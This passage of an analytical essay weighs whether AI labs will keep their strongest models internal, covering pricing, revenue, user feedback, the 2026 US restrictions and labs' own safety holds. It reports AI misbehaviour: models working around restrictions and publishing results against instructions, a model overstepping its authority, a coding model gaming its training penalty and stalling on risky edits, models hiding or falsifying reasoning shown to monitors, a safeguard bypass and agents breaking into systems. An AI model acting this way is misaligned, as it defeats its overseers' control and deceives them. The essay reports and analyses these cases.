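| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 / $40 |
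| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $2 / $10, doubling in December |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | $1.50 / $7.50 |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | $1.50 / $4.50 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8 / $40 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 / $10 |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | $3 / $15 |

Fable 5.2 could have affected the release date and price of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI can't have built the model in response, because training takes months. Anthropic cut the price of its top model by a fifth with Fable 5.2, and eight days later OpenAI cut the price of Astra by a fifth, to the same level. Google sold Carbon at half price for its first three weeks. These price cuts look like competition for customers who are deciding where to move their work.

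The dates are weaker evidence. These companies release so many models that some will land in the same fortnight by chance. Anthropic also had a stock-market listing ten days after Fable 5.2 went on sale, and it had been trying to please customers for months. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that in September Anthropic advertised 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biology questions, while OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. But a company that improves its product before selling shares is responding to investors, so the listing is a form of the same pressure.

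Even after the November releases, Anthropic and OpenAI had the much stronger unreleased models that Mills described, so competition hadn't forced them to sell their best. To keep its customers, a lab needs to match the best model its rivals sell, and if it is far enough ahead, it can do that with its second-best. The releases show that labs still feel pressure to release something good quickly, which is a good argument against permanent secrecy but much weaker evidence about the size of the gap.

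### What a six-month hold would cost

Suppose a lab has $17 billion in quarterly revenue, about as much as Anthropic had in the third quarter, and a new model ready for sale. If it releases the model and its revenue grows by 45% a quarter, close to Anthropic's latest rate, it takes in $60.4 billion over the next six months. If it holds the model back, its revenue depends on how well its older models sell.

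| Quarterly revenue during the hold | Six-month revenue | Revenue forgone | Forgone after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 20% a quarter | $44.9 billion | $15.5 billion | about $10 billion |
| Stays flat | $34.0 billion | $26.4 billion | about $17 billion |
| Falls 20% a quarter | $24.5 billion | $35.9 billion | about $24 billion |

The last column assumes that about a third of the lost revenue would have gone to serving customers, partner fees and marketing, the same share as at Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

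The lab still has to pay for its chips. Anthropic expects to have all the capacity it ordered from SpaceXAI in December 2026 and will then owe about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is $18.6 billion over six months. Its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft would add about $15 billion if it spread the payments evenly, though the early payments may be smaller. If its revenue stayed flat, the lab would have nothing left for staff or other costs after paying these four suppliers.

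A lab as rich as Anthropic could survive a $17 billion loss. Its cash in June plus the money from its listing came to about $210 billion, so the loss would use up about 8% of that. From 2027, it could also cancel the SpaceXAI contract with 90 days' notice.

But the lab would get little for its $17 billion, which is roughly three times what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The older models still need chips to serve customers, so holding the new model back frees chips for research only if customers leave. The main benefit is that rivals can't use the new model for six months.

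The example probably overstates the cost because it attributes all the growth to the new model. Anthropic has had more demand than it can serve, and releasing a new model doesn't give it more chips. If the lab grew by 25% a quarter with the new model and not at all without it, a six-month hold would cost about $14 billion in revenue, about half the example's figure.

### Ways around the pressure

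A lab might be able to keep growing on older models. Even in its disappointing third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Its second-quarter revenue was more than double the first quarter's, even though it had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. As long as customers are waiting for capacity, a lab can use its chips to serve an older model, though perhaps at a lower price. This is a strong argument that a lab could delay a release for a few months. It is weaker for a delay of a year or more, because Anthropic kept releasing other models throughout 2026 and never had to depend on old ones while its rivals improved theirs.

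A lab could also win over investors by showing them what its best model can do, without selling it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicised mathematical results from unreleased models, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented. Restricting a model can itself be good publicity. When Anthropic limited Mythos to a consortium of partners in April, the computer scientist Paulo Shakarian told Fortune (2026) that this was both a responsible safety measure and a way of showing that Anthropic was leading the industry.

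Private demonstrations are now easier for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because American disclosure rules generally stop listed companies like Anthropic from giving important information only to chosen investors, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. Anthropic can still hold public demonstrations, but then its rivals learn about them too. Demonstrations also don't bring in the money needed to pay suppliers. Investors can cover the bills for a while if they believe that revenue will come later, but with commitments of $895 billion, they would have to believe it for a long time. In October, OpenAI reportedly told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, so it was relying on sales of a released model to persuade them.

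The third way around the pressure is to sell products instead of access to the model. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a company with a long lead can charge a high price for access, but when several labs are almost tied, access gets cheap and the profit is in the products built on top. A lab with a narrow lead may therefore do best by keeping its newest model for its own products, such as a coding tool or a design program, while competitors build with older models. Mills reports that some people at the labs see a similar arrangement as an answer to safety problems. They would sell outsiders products for business, science or mathematics and keep the underlying model inside the company.

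This is the most serious of the replies because it would let a lab earn money from its best model without releasing it. Customers would get some of the benefit, so the gap would be smaller than if the lab kept the model to itself. But they could use it only for tasks the lab chose, and a lab that never offered a research tool would keep its advantage in AI research. However, Big Technology expects the change to demolish the revenue from selling access. Any lab that was nearly as good and kept selling access could take those customers.

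Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea in an interview in July 2026. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". His statement is evidence of what OpenAI wants the public and its customers to expect, but he didn't say how soon they would get each model, and a company that sells access has a strong reason to reassure the businesses that depend on it. Better evidence came that November, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all began selling new flagship models through their APIs, and OpenAI and Anthropic charged less than they had for their previous ones.

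## What developers learn and gain from wide use: feedback, data and recruits

Customers run into failures that a lab's tests missed, and their work gives the lab records of real tasks to train on. Their reactions and usage show which answers they prefer and which abilities they want. A popular model may also make hiring easier. Even a lab with plenty of cash would lose these benefits if it stopped releasing models. But a lab with thousands of AI agents working for it gets task records from those agents too, so it may need customers less.

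### Training on customers' reactions

Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, trains its model Composer partly in simulated coding environments. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, so Cursor also trains Composer on how its customers respond. It puts a version of the model into the product, turns their responses into rewards and uses these to adjust the model. It then checks the new version on benchmarks and ships it. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens.

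Cursor tested the result by giving some users the new version and others the old one. Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Those gains are small, but Cursor can run several cycles a day. Cursor reports a larger effect from similar training on Tab, its tool for suggesting edits. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them 28% more often, though other changes to the model may have contributed. Cursor made all of these measurements itself.

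This kind of training works best when the feedback is about the model the company is training. Jackson and colleagues warn that feedback on a different model makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. This gives companies a reason to release their newest model, because reactions to last year's model are less useful for improving this year's.

A lab that stops releasing models also leaves this data to its competitors. According to *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor started from an open-source model and specialised it around how its customers work. Sequoia calls the result frontier-class at coding. Even if that overstates the model's ability, having many users can apparently make up for some of what a company lacks in pre-training.

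However, labs can't train on everything their customers do. In 2025 Anthropic changed its terms so that it could train on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they switched this off. Before that, users had to switch it on (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *Data policies* (2025) rule out training on code or prompts that commercial customers send to its coding tool, unless they choose to provide them for training. Businesses bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so it probably can't train on much of the work that customers pay most for.

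### What staff and agents can replace

GitHub, the code-sharing platform owned by Microsoft, built the first models for its coding assistant, Copilot, from public data and hand-written code samples. It later added data from Microsoft employees' use of the assistant, and users then accepted more of its suggestions in several languages. But GitHub wanted data from a wider range of uses, so it decided to train on individual subscribers' data from 24 April 2026 unless they opted out, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. It exempted business customers. Even a company with as many employees as Microsoft expected to learn more from outsiders.

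A frontier lab's internal data has some advantages over customer data. No customer contract stops the lab from training on its own agents' work, and it can follow each task to the end to see whether the code went into use or the experiment succeeded. The lab would probably have enough data, too. If it has 4,000 staff and each person's agents use 500,000 tokens in five hours, which a single busy coding agent could do, the lab produces two billion tokens in the time that Cursor's cycle takes.

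Customers' opinions also matter less for AI research, because researchers can often measure whether an idea worked. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. On a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, the model found a better way to lower the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made at each step). Training then took fewer steps, which showed that the idea worked. Other participants, who had no access to the model, then used the idea in a series of record-breaking submissions.

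Much of what people want from a model is harder to measure. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that models revising an answer fixed the problem significantly more often when they had feedback from a user. When a model needed the feedback to fix the problem, AI judges often failed to recognise the corrected answer and preferred the worse one. A lab that replaced its users with AI judges could therefore make its model less helpful while its own scores went up. The experiment tested single answers, and better judges may make fewer of these mistakes, but the result is a good reason to doubt that agents can replace users everywhere.

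Automation also reduces how often people give feedback. Composer's users respond within about an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect them to check in every few hours or less often as agents take on longer tasks. They think the feedback will be clearer, because users will judge a finished result. Inside a highly automated lab, a few thousand people might supervise an enormous amount of work, so there would be few human judgements relative to the number of tokens.

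Whether a lab can do without outside feedback depends on what it wants the model for. This is a rough guide:

| Feedback | Can internal use supply it? | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an experiment improved a model | Yes, usually by measurement | AI research |
| Whether code runs and programmers keep it | Mostly, for the kinds of code the lab writes | Coding tools |
| Whether people who don't know the model well can get what they need | Only partly, because staff know its quirks | General assistants |
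| Whether an answer helps in a particular workplace | Rarely | Medicine, law and other professions |
| How people try to misuse the model | Partly, through hired testers | Safeguards for public products |

Medicine is a good example of why the workplace matters. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) used feedback from routine clinical work to predict which of a medical AI system's answers users would reject. Success depended as much on the context around a question as on the question itself. An AI lab's staff could write medical questions but couldn't easily reproduce that context.

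Releasing a model also shows a lab which abilities people want, but the lab can learn much of this from older models and from other companies' products. In September 2026, OpenAI announced Dots, agents that work on a user's ongoing tasks without waiting for instructions. According to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026), a similar agent from Meta had surged in popularity a week earlier. OpenAI must have started work on Dots before then, but Meta's agent was enough to show that people wanted such a product. The exception is an ability that no public model has yet, because people may not know they want it until they can try it.

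Automated research weakens the feedback argument for wide release, but mainly for models built to do research. A lab can get most of the feedback it needs to improve an AI researcher from its own staff, agents and experiments, but it still needs outside users to improve a general assistant.

### Failures that tests miss

A developer can only test for problems it has thought of. *MonitrLLM* (2026) starts from the premise that many problems become visible only when people use a model for their own purposes. It presents a tool for collecting users' conversations, along with what they were trying to do and how satisfied they were.

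OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this, but the company's own employees found the problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, while this one often kept looking for a way around it. It also published its benchmark result on a public site against instructions. Existing tests had caught none of this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step could look harmless alone. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited internal access.

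This is strong evidence that real use finds failures that tests miss, but it doesn't show that the use has to be public. Cursor found problems among paying customers, though its own training method had caused them. Cursor used to discard training examples in which its model, Composer, issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people want their work done, but a lab's own engineers would also complain about a coding agent that did these things.

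*Beware delaying public deployment*, published in AI Futures Notes by the group behind *AI 2027*, argues more broadly that full public release is valuable for understanding what models can really do and for making society aware of it, and that giving access only to a few selected partners loses most of the benefits. In a footnote, the author concedes that internal use may help a developer judge whether its model behaves as intended, but would rather see models used first in settings where less is at stake than AI research.

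Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted that labs would hold back their best models, and their group is urging labs not to. Most of the benefits in their argument go to the public. Legislators learn what AI can do, and outside researchers get better models to study. A lab that cared only about its own position would gain little from either, so the argument is better support for the view that labs should release their best models than for the prediction that they will.

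### How OpenAI's case for gradual release has changed

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing increasingly capable systems and learning from how people use each one. In an early statement of the idea, OpenAI argued that society must have time to adjust to more capable AI, and said that real-world use had helped it write more precise rules about harmful behaviour.

In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* turned this into a more general argument for release, that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and it attributed its decision to hold back GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to that view. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and it reasoned that the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

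Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this history. According to The Decoder, he argued that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reported that he also thought the new account tilted the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right, OpenAI first used iterative deployment to release models cautiously and later used it to justify releasing them by default.

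Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. Altman put more weight on society than on the company's own learning. He argued that people need time to understand each level of AI and adapt to it, and that it is much better for many people to hold the power that comes with AI than for a handful of companies to. He also said OpenAI might sometimes have to give people less freedom to use its models in return for more protection against their dangers.

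Three months later, OpenAI described its internal trial of the long-running model as iterative deployment too. Altman made a similar argument at a conference in November, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems and government systems. He called these incidents learning experiences and said the only known way to make the technology safe was to confront reality, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). California's attorney general had just sued over one of the incidents, alleging that OpenAI had failed to contain experimental systems, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

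The doctrine therefore has much less bearing on public release than it used to. A company could follow the July version by giving each new model to a few hundred employees, watching closely and never selling it. The 2025 version already allowed OpenAI to restrict a risky model to trusted users, or to release tools the model made rather than the model. Altman's argument about power is harder to satisfy this way, because it requires people outside the company to have the technology.

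In November 2026 OpenAI also announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which outside experts from METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations examine its models, safeguards and monitoring on site. They may find problems that staff overlook, but a few expert teams can't show how millions of people would use a model.

### Researchers and partners

If AI researchers are as scarce as Stix and colleagues believe, being able to attract them is very valuable to a lab. A public model helps because candidates can try it, and businesses can build products on it before deciding on a closer partnership. A lab that kept everything internal would have to persuade both groups with promises and demonstrations.

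Exclusive access could attract researchers too. In the first section's invented example, AI makes insiders six times as fast and outsiders three times as fast, so a researcher could double their output by joining the lab. This attraction would disappear if the lab sold access to the same model. It would be strongest for people at universities and small companies, since researchers at competing frontier labs may already have internal models nearly as good.

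If AI agents do most of a lab's coding and run most of its experiments, the lab would need fewer engineers, and a popular product would matter less for recruiting them. The few people who decide what the agents should work on would become more valuable, and they would gain the most from access to the best model.

Secrecy could put off some potential recruits, since they might want to publish their work or see people use it. But researchers don't always favour release. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 because its own researchers raised concerns, and a lab that ignored such warnings could lose the people who gave them. A lab can also tell candidates it has a stronger model without releasing it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they publicised their unreleased models' mathematical results.

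## The view that governments and safety concerns, not research secrecy, will hold models back

Some people expect models to stay inside labs longer because officials or developers may judge them too dangerous for outsiders to use. These judgements would have little to do with a lab's research plans, so a lab could keep its best model internal for months even if it had customers waiting and did not fear its rivals.

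This view has the most events supporting it. Between February and November 2026, Anthropic kept a powerful hacking model from the public, and the US government forced the company to withdraw two more models. OpenAI limited one launch at the government's request and shelved another over safety. No one gave research secrecy as the reason in any of these cases. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, though. The fictional company in *AI 2027* cites danger as a pretext for keeping its research secret.

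### Why officials might want secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the national security case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, after which a lead of months could decide a military contest. He thought American labs guarded their secrets no better than ordinary start-ups and that China would steal them. He expected the US government to step in by 2027 or 2028 and move the core researchers into a secure facility.

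Keeping a model from the public helps with only some of these worries, and it does little to prevent theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If the model can do AI research, the thief gains the equivalent of a research staff, though running it still takes chips. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, and spies can steal a model that nobody outside the company has used, as they do in *AI 2027*. The risk of theft is therefore a much better reason to spend more on security and give fewer employees access to the weights than to keep the model from customers.

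Withholding a model does more to stop foreign labs from distilling it or using it as a research tool. A developer could instead sell only to customers it has vetted, if the vetting works.

A model that finds unknown flaws in software is most valuable to an intelligence agency that has it alone, because a public release would let foreign governments find and repair the same flaws. Agencies that protect hospitals and banks want defenders to have the model before the public does. Both kinds of agency have a reason to delay public release, but for the protective agencies that reason weakens once defenders have repaired the flaws.

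American policy in 2026 mostly followed the defenders' reasoning. The Trump administration had resisted regulating AI. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* attributes its change of course to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, naming Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

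The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme. Developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the government would help to choose. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. The order lists theft by adversaries among its concerns, but its definition of a covered model does not include skill at AI research. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

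### The restrictions of June 2026

Ten days later, the government used compulsion.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreigners to use either model, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempts some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. OpenAI begins a limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
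| 30 June | The department withdraws the licence requirement |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which it uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department often uses these letters to restrict chip sales to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals anywhere, including those in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

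Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for the letter: a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found that the department was using both in new ways. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

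The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can easily check the claim.

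Anthropic regained permission after it trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts ordinary coding more often. The company promised to give officials early access to any future model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so they can test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. The dispute ended in under three weeks, but the promise adds a step to the release of such models.

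Anthropic objected that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It did not object to government power over releases as such, but asked for a transparent process set in law and based on technical facts. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accepted a limited release as a short-term step but argued against making limited releases the default, because they keep the best tools from users and defenders. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer.

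Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports wider opposition to the government's intervention. Sacks warned that the United States was departing from its strategy for winning the AI race. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that labs improve quickly because they keep overtaking one another. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the intervention "hugely bearish" for investors, who might value labs less if the government could delay their best products. But a founder who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic said he wanted clear regulation, because it was hard to build when the rules kept changing.

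The public could not use Fable 5 for 19 days, while the letter still allowed Anthropic's American staff to use it. This widened the gap between internal and public models against Anthropic's wishes. The effect was brief, and by November both companies were selling newer flagship models to anyone. The episode is strong evidence that a government can open a gap overnight, but much weaker evidence that it will keep one open.

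### What officials have said about release since

In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own partners. A White House official replied that the White House did not approve releases by private companies. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. By mid-October the administration hadn't published its framework, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether skill at AI research would bring a model under it.

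On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* gives the details:

- Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, and try to ensure that the models don't break into other systems.
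- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

These terms set no date or condition for release, so a company could comply whether it sold its best model immediately or kept it internal for years. The accord matters more for how labs use models internally, since the monitoring starts during training.

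Officials have since talked mostly about incidents. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, told a television interviewer that the government had to be "the cop on the beat" and was considering mandatory incident reports, but that it should stay informed without holding companies back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A bill in Congress would go further by making developers submit powerful models to the NSA 30 days before deployment, a period that could be extended by another 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that developers could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. So even the bill would probably delay deployment by a month or two, unless the NSA demanded changes that took longer.

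### Whether Chinese models make withholding pointless

If foreign customers can get an equally dangerous model from a Chinese company, withholding an American one costs American labs money and protects nobody. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American models on cybersecurity, and that developers were increasingly using open-weight Chinese models to save money. Anthropic's test of Kimi K2.7 seems to support this objection to withholding models.

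That test shows that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5, so withdrawing Fable 5 over that finding did little good. It doesn't show that Kimi matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic said could find and exploit flaws better than any other model. Whether the Chinese models had caught up depends on which tests one trusts, and Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own product.

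The objection also depends on how far Chinese models trail American ones. If they trail by four months, a four-month delay in release gives defenders time to repair flaws before anyone can buy a model that can exploit them. A year's delay would leave eight months in which attackers could use a Chinese model but defenders couldn't use the better American one.

There is less reason to withhold a hacking tool that a close Chinese rival already has. But there may be more reason to withhold a research tool, because a nearly equal rival could use it to take the lead. American politicians draw both conclusions. Trump has used the fear of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips, and protection for model weights and algorithmic secrets. He argues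 that a longer American lead would give companies room to develop models more carefully.

### What developers held back themselves

Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and later gave Mythos Preview to a small group of partners in a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. AI Futures Notes points out that Anthropic still hadn't released the model publicly four months after that first internal use. The post argues that Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because the model wasn't capable enough to pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

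In the meantime, Anthropic did sell a close relative, Fable 5, with the strongest safeguards it had ever used. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards. It made them block many harmless requests so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. Anthropic seems to have been trying to sell what it could, since it would have had little reason to launch Fable 5 if it had wanted to keep Mythos-class models for its own research. However, according to AI Futures Notes, it has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research, so research value may still affect what outsiders get.

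OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. The company shelved the planned October release in late September, after the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters' account of a Wall Street Journal report. Safeguards against malicious customers wouldn't solve that problem, because the model could overstep while working for an honest one. On 18 November, OpenAI said it had needed more time to bring the model up to its safety standards and had also paused some training, according to Inc. Russia. The day before, it had put GPT-6.2 Astra on public sale. If GPT-6.2 was a suitable replacement, the hold delayed OpenAI's flagship line by several weeks at most.

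### Staff who doubt their models can be released

Mills's 24 November report suggests that models may be held back for longer. Her unnamed sources said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. They worried mainly about control. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests that reward them in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safety rules. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

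Some of the sources thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would put profit before safety. If they are right, a hasty release would be more likely than a long hold.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither company said it planned to keep its best models permanently internal.

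Two dozen sources are a lot for a story about internal debates, and the companies' replies fit its main claim that safety was affecting their schedules. But the report doesn't give the number of sources at each company or the number who had used the models, and "many employees" could be a majority or a vocal minority. Worried people have more reason to call a reporter than satisfied ones, and a source may want to influence a pending company decision. The companies also have a commercial reason not to dispute that their unreleased models are astonishingly powerful. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report names no employees, and Inc. Russia adds that outsiders can't verify the claims while the models' characteristics remain secret.

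The report is good evidence that some insiders want to end public release of frontier models and that the companies were discussing the idea, but weak evidence of how dangerous the models are or what the companies will decide.

### Whether automation makes these holds more likely

Some of these holds would have happened without the automation of AI research. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, when models couldn't do research. The June order, the Commerce letter and the bill in Congress are about cyberattacks, and the bill also covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Officials would have the same reasons to restrict a model that was excellent at hacking but useless for improving AI.

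Finding a flaw in a large program and fixing a training run both require a model to read unfamiliar code, try things and keep working for hours, so the two skills tend to come together. The same training could therefore lead to both more automated research and more models being held back.

Automation can also delay releases if models gain dangerous abilities faster than people can build safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that once a year a lab's models gain an ability that needs new safeguards, and that the safeguards take four months to build. The lab is then holding back a model a third of the time. If automation doubles the pace of model development but safeguards still take four months, that share rises to two-thirds. If it triples the pace, the lab is always holding back a model. But if automation speeds up safeguards as much as models, the share stays at a third.

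Some safety work does speed up this way. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attempts to break its safeguards, or about a thousand chips running for a month. But a government review that takes 30 days won't get shorter because the lab has better AI. The control problems in Mills' report are harder still. Her sources said that researchers had no technical solution for the most advanced models, and more chips may not help them find one. Cleverer models could slow the work if they get better at deceiving the people who test them.

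A model's skill at AI research can also be a safety reason to withhold it. AI Futures Notes favours public release, but says its biggest downside is plausibly that it helps other developers, which speeds up everyone's research and shrinks the leader's advantage. A cautious lab could weigh this downside more heavily and withhold the model to slow the AI race.

Fear of automated research could also narrow the gap if it leads labs or governments to restrict internal use. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that American law make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Officials could also block training or deployment if a model's abilities exceeded its safeguards. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, and it has moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January to improve security. Under a 90-day wait, a lab could sell a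 model to the public before its own researchers used it to build the next one. AI Futures Notes goes further, proposing that companies release research-capable models before using them internally for AI research.

Washington has begun to pay attention to automated research itself. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The framework is only a proposal, and disclosure alone wouldn't delay a release.

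How a lab treats internal use is the best available check on its motives. A model that ignores its limits is dangerous inside a company too, since staff may give it access to code, chips and the training of its successor. If a lab calls such a model too dangerous to sell but lets it work on the next model with no extra precautions, the safety explanation is hard to believe. OpenAI has paused training and built a system that monitors the jobs its models run and stops dangerous ones, and both count in its favour. Anthropic's delayed training run also counts in its favour, because the delay slowed the company's own research.

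## Partial release: smaller versions, selected customers and blocked uses

A lab with a strong new model can release it partially, by selling a smaller version, limiting it to selected customers or blocking some uses. The right combination of these would let the lab collect most of the revenue that pushes it towards release, while denying outsiders the ability it most wants for itself. Both main positions on whether the gap will widen would then be partly right.

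| Course | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper version only | Most everyday ability | An edge on long, hard tasks | High volume at lower prices |
| Vetted customers only | Nothing, or a restricted version | Control over who uses the full model | Small, unless many customers qualify |
| Product built on the model | Results on tasks the lab chose | The model itself | Subscriptions |
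| High prices and usage limits | As much as they can afford | Heavier and cheaper use | High per chip |
| Blocked uses | Everything except the blocked work | The blocked ability | Nearly all |

### A cheaper version

The fictional lab in *AI 2027* sells mini versions instead of its best models. In November 2026, real labs sold cheaper models alongside their flagships. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day as GPT-6.2 Astra, at a quarter of the price. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI claimed Sol came within half a point of Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost.

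Anthropic's range of models gives a better idea of what the public would lose if a lab sold only its cheaper model. Anthropic reported these scores itself in *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Test | Opus 5.5 (cheaper) | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work (AA-Briefcase, Elo rating) | 1800 | 1785 |
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 45.5% | 49.1% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 58.7% | 74.6% |
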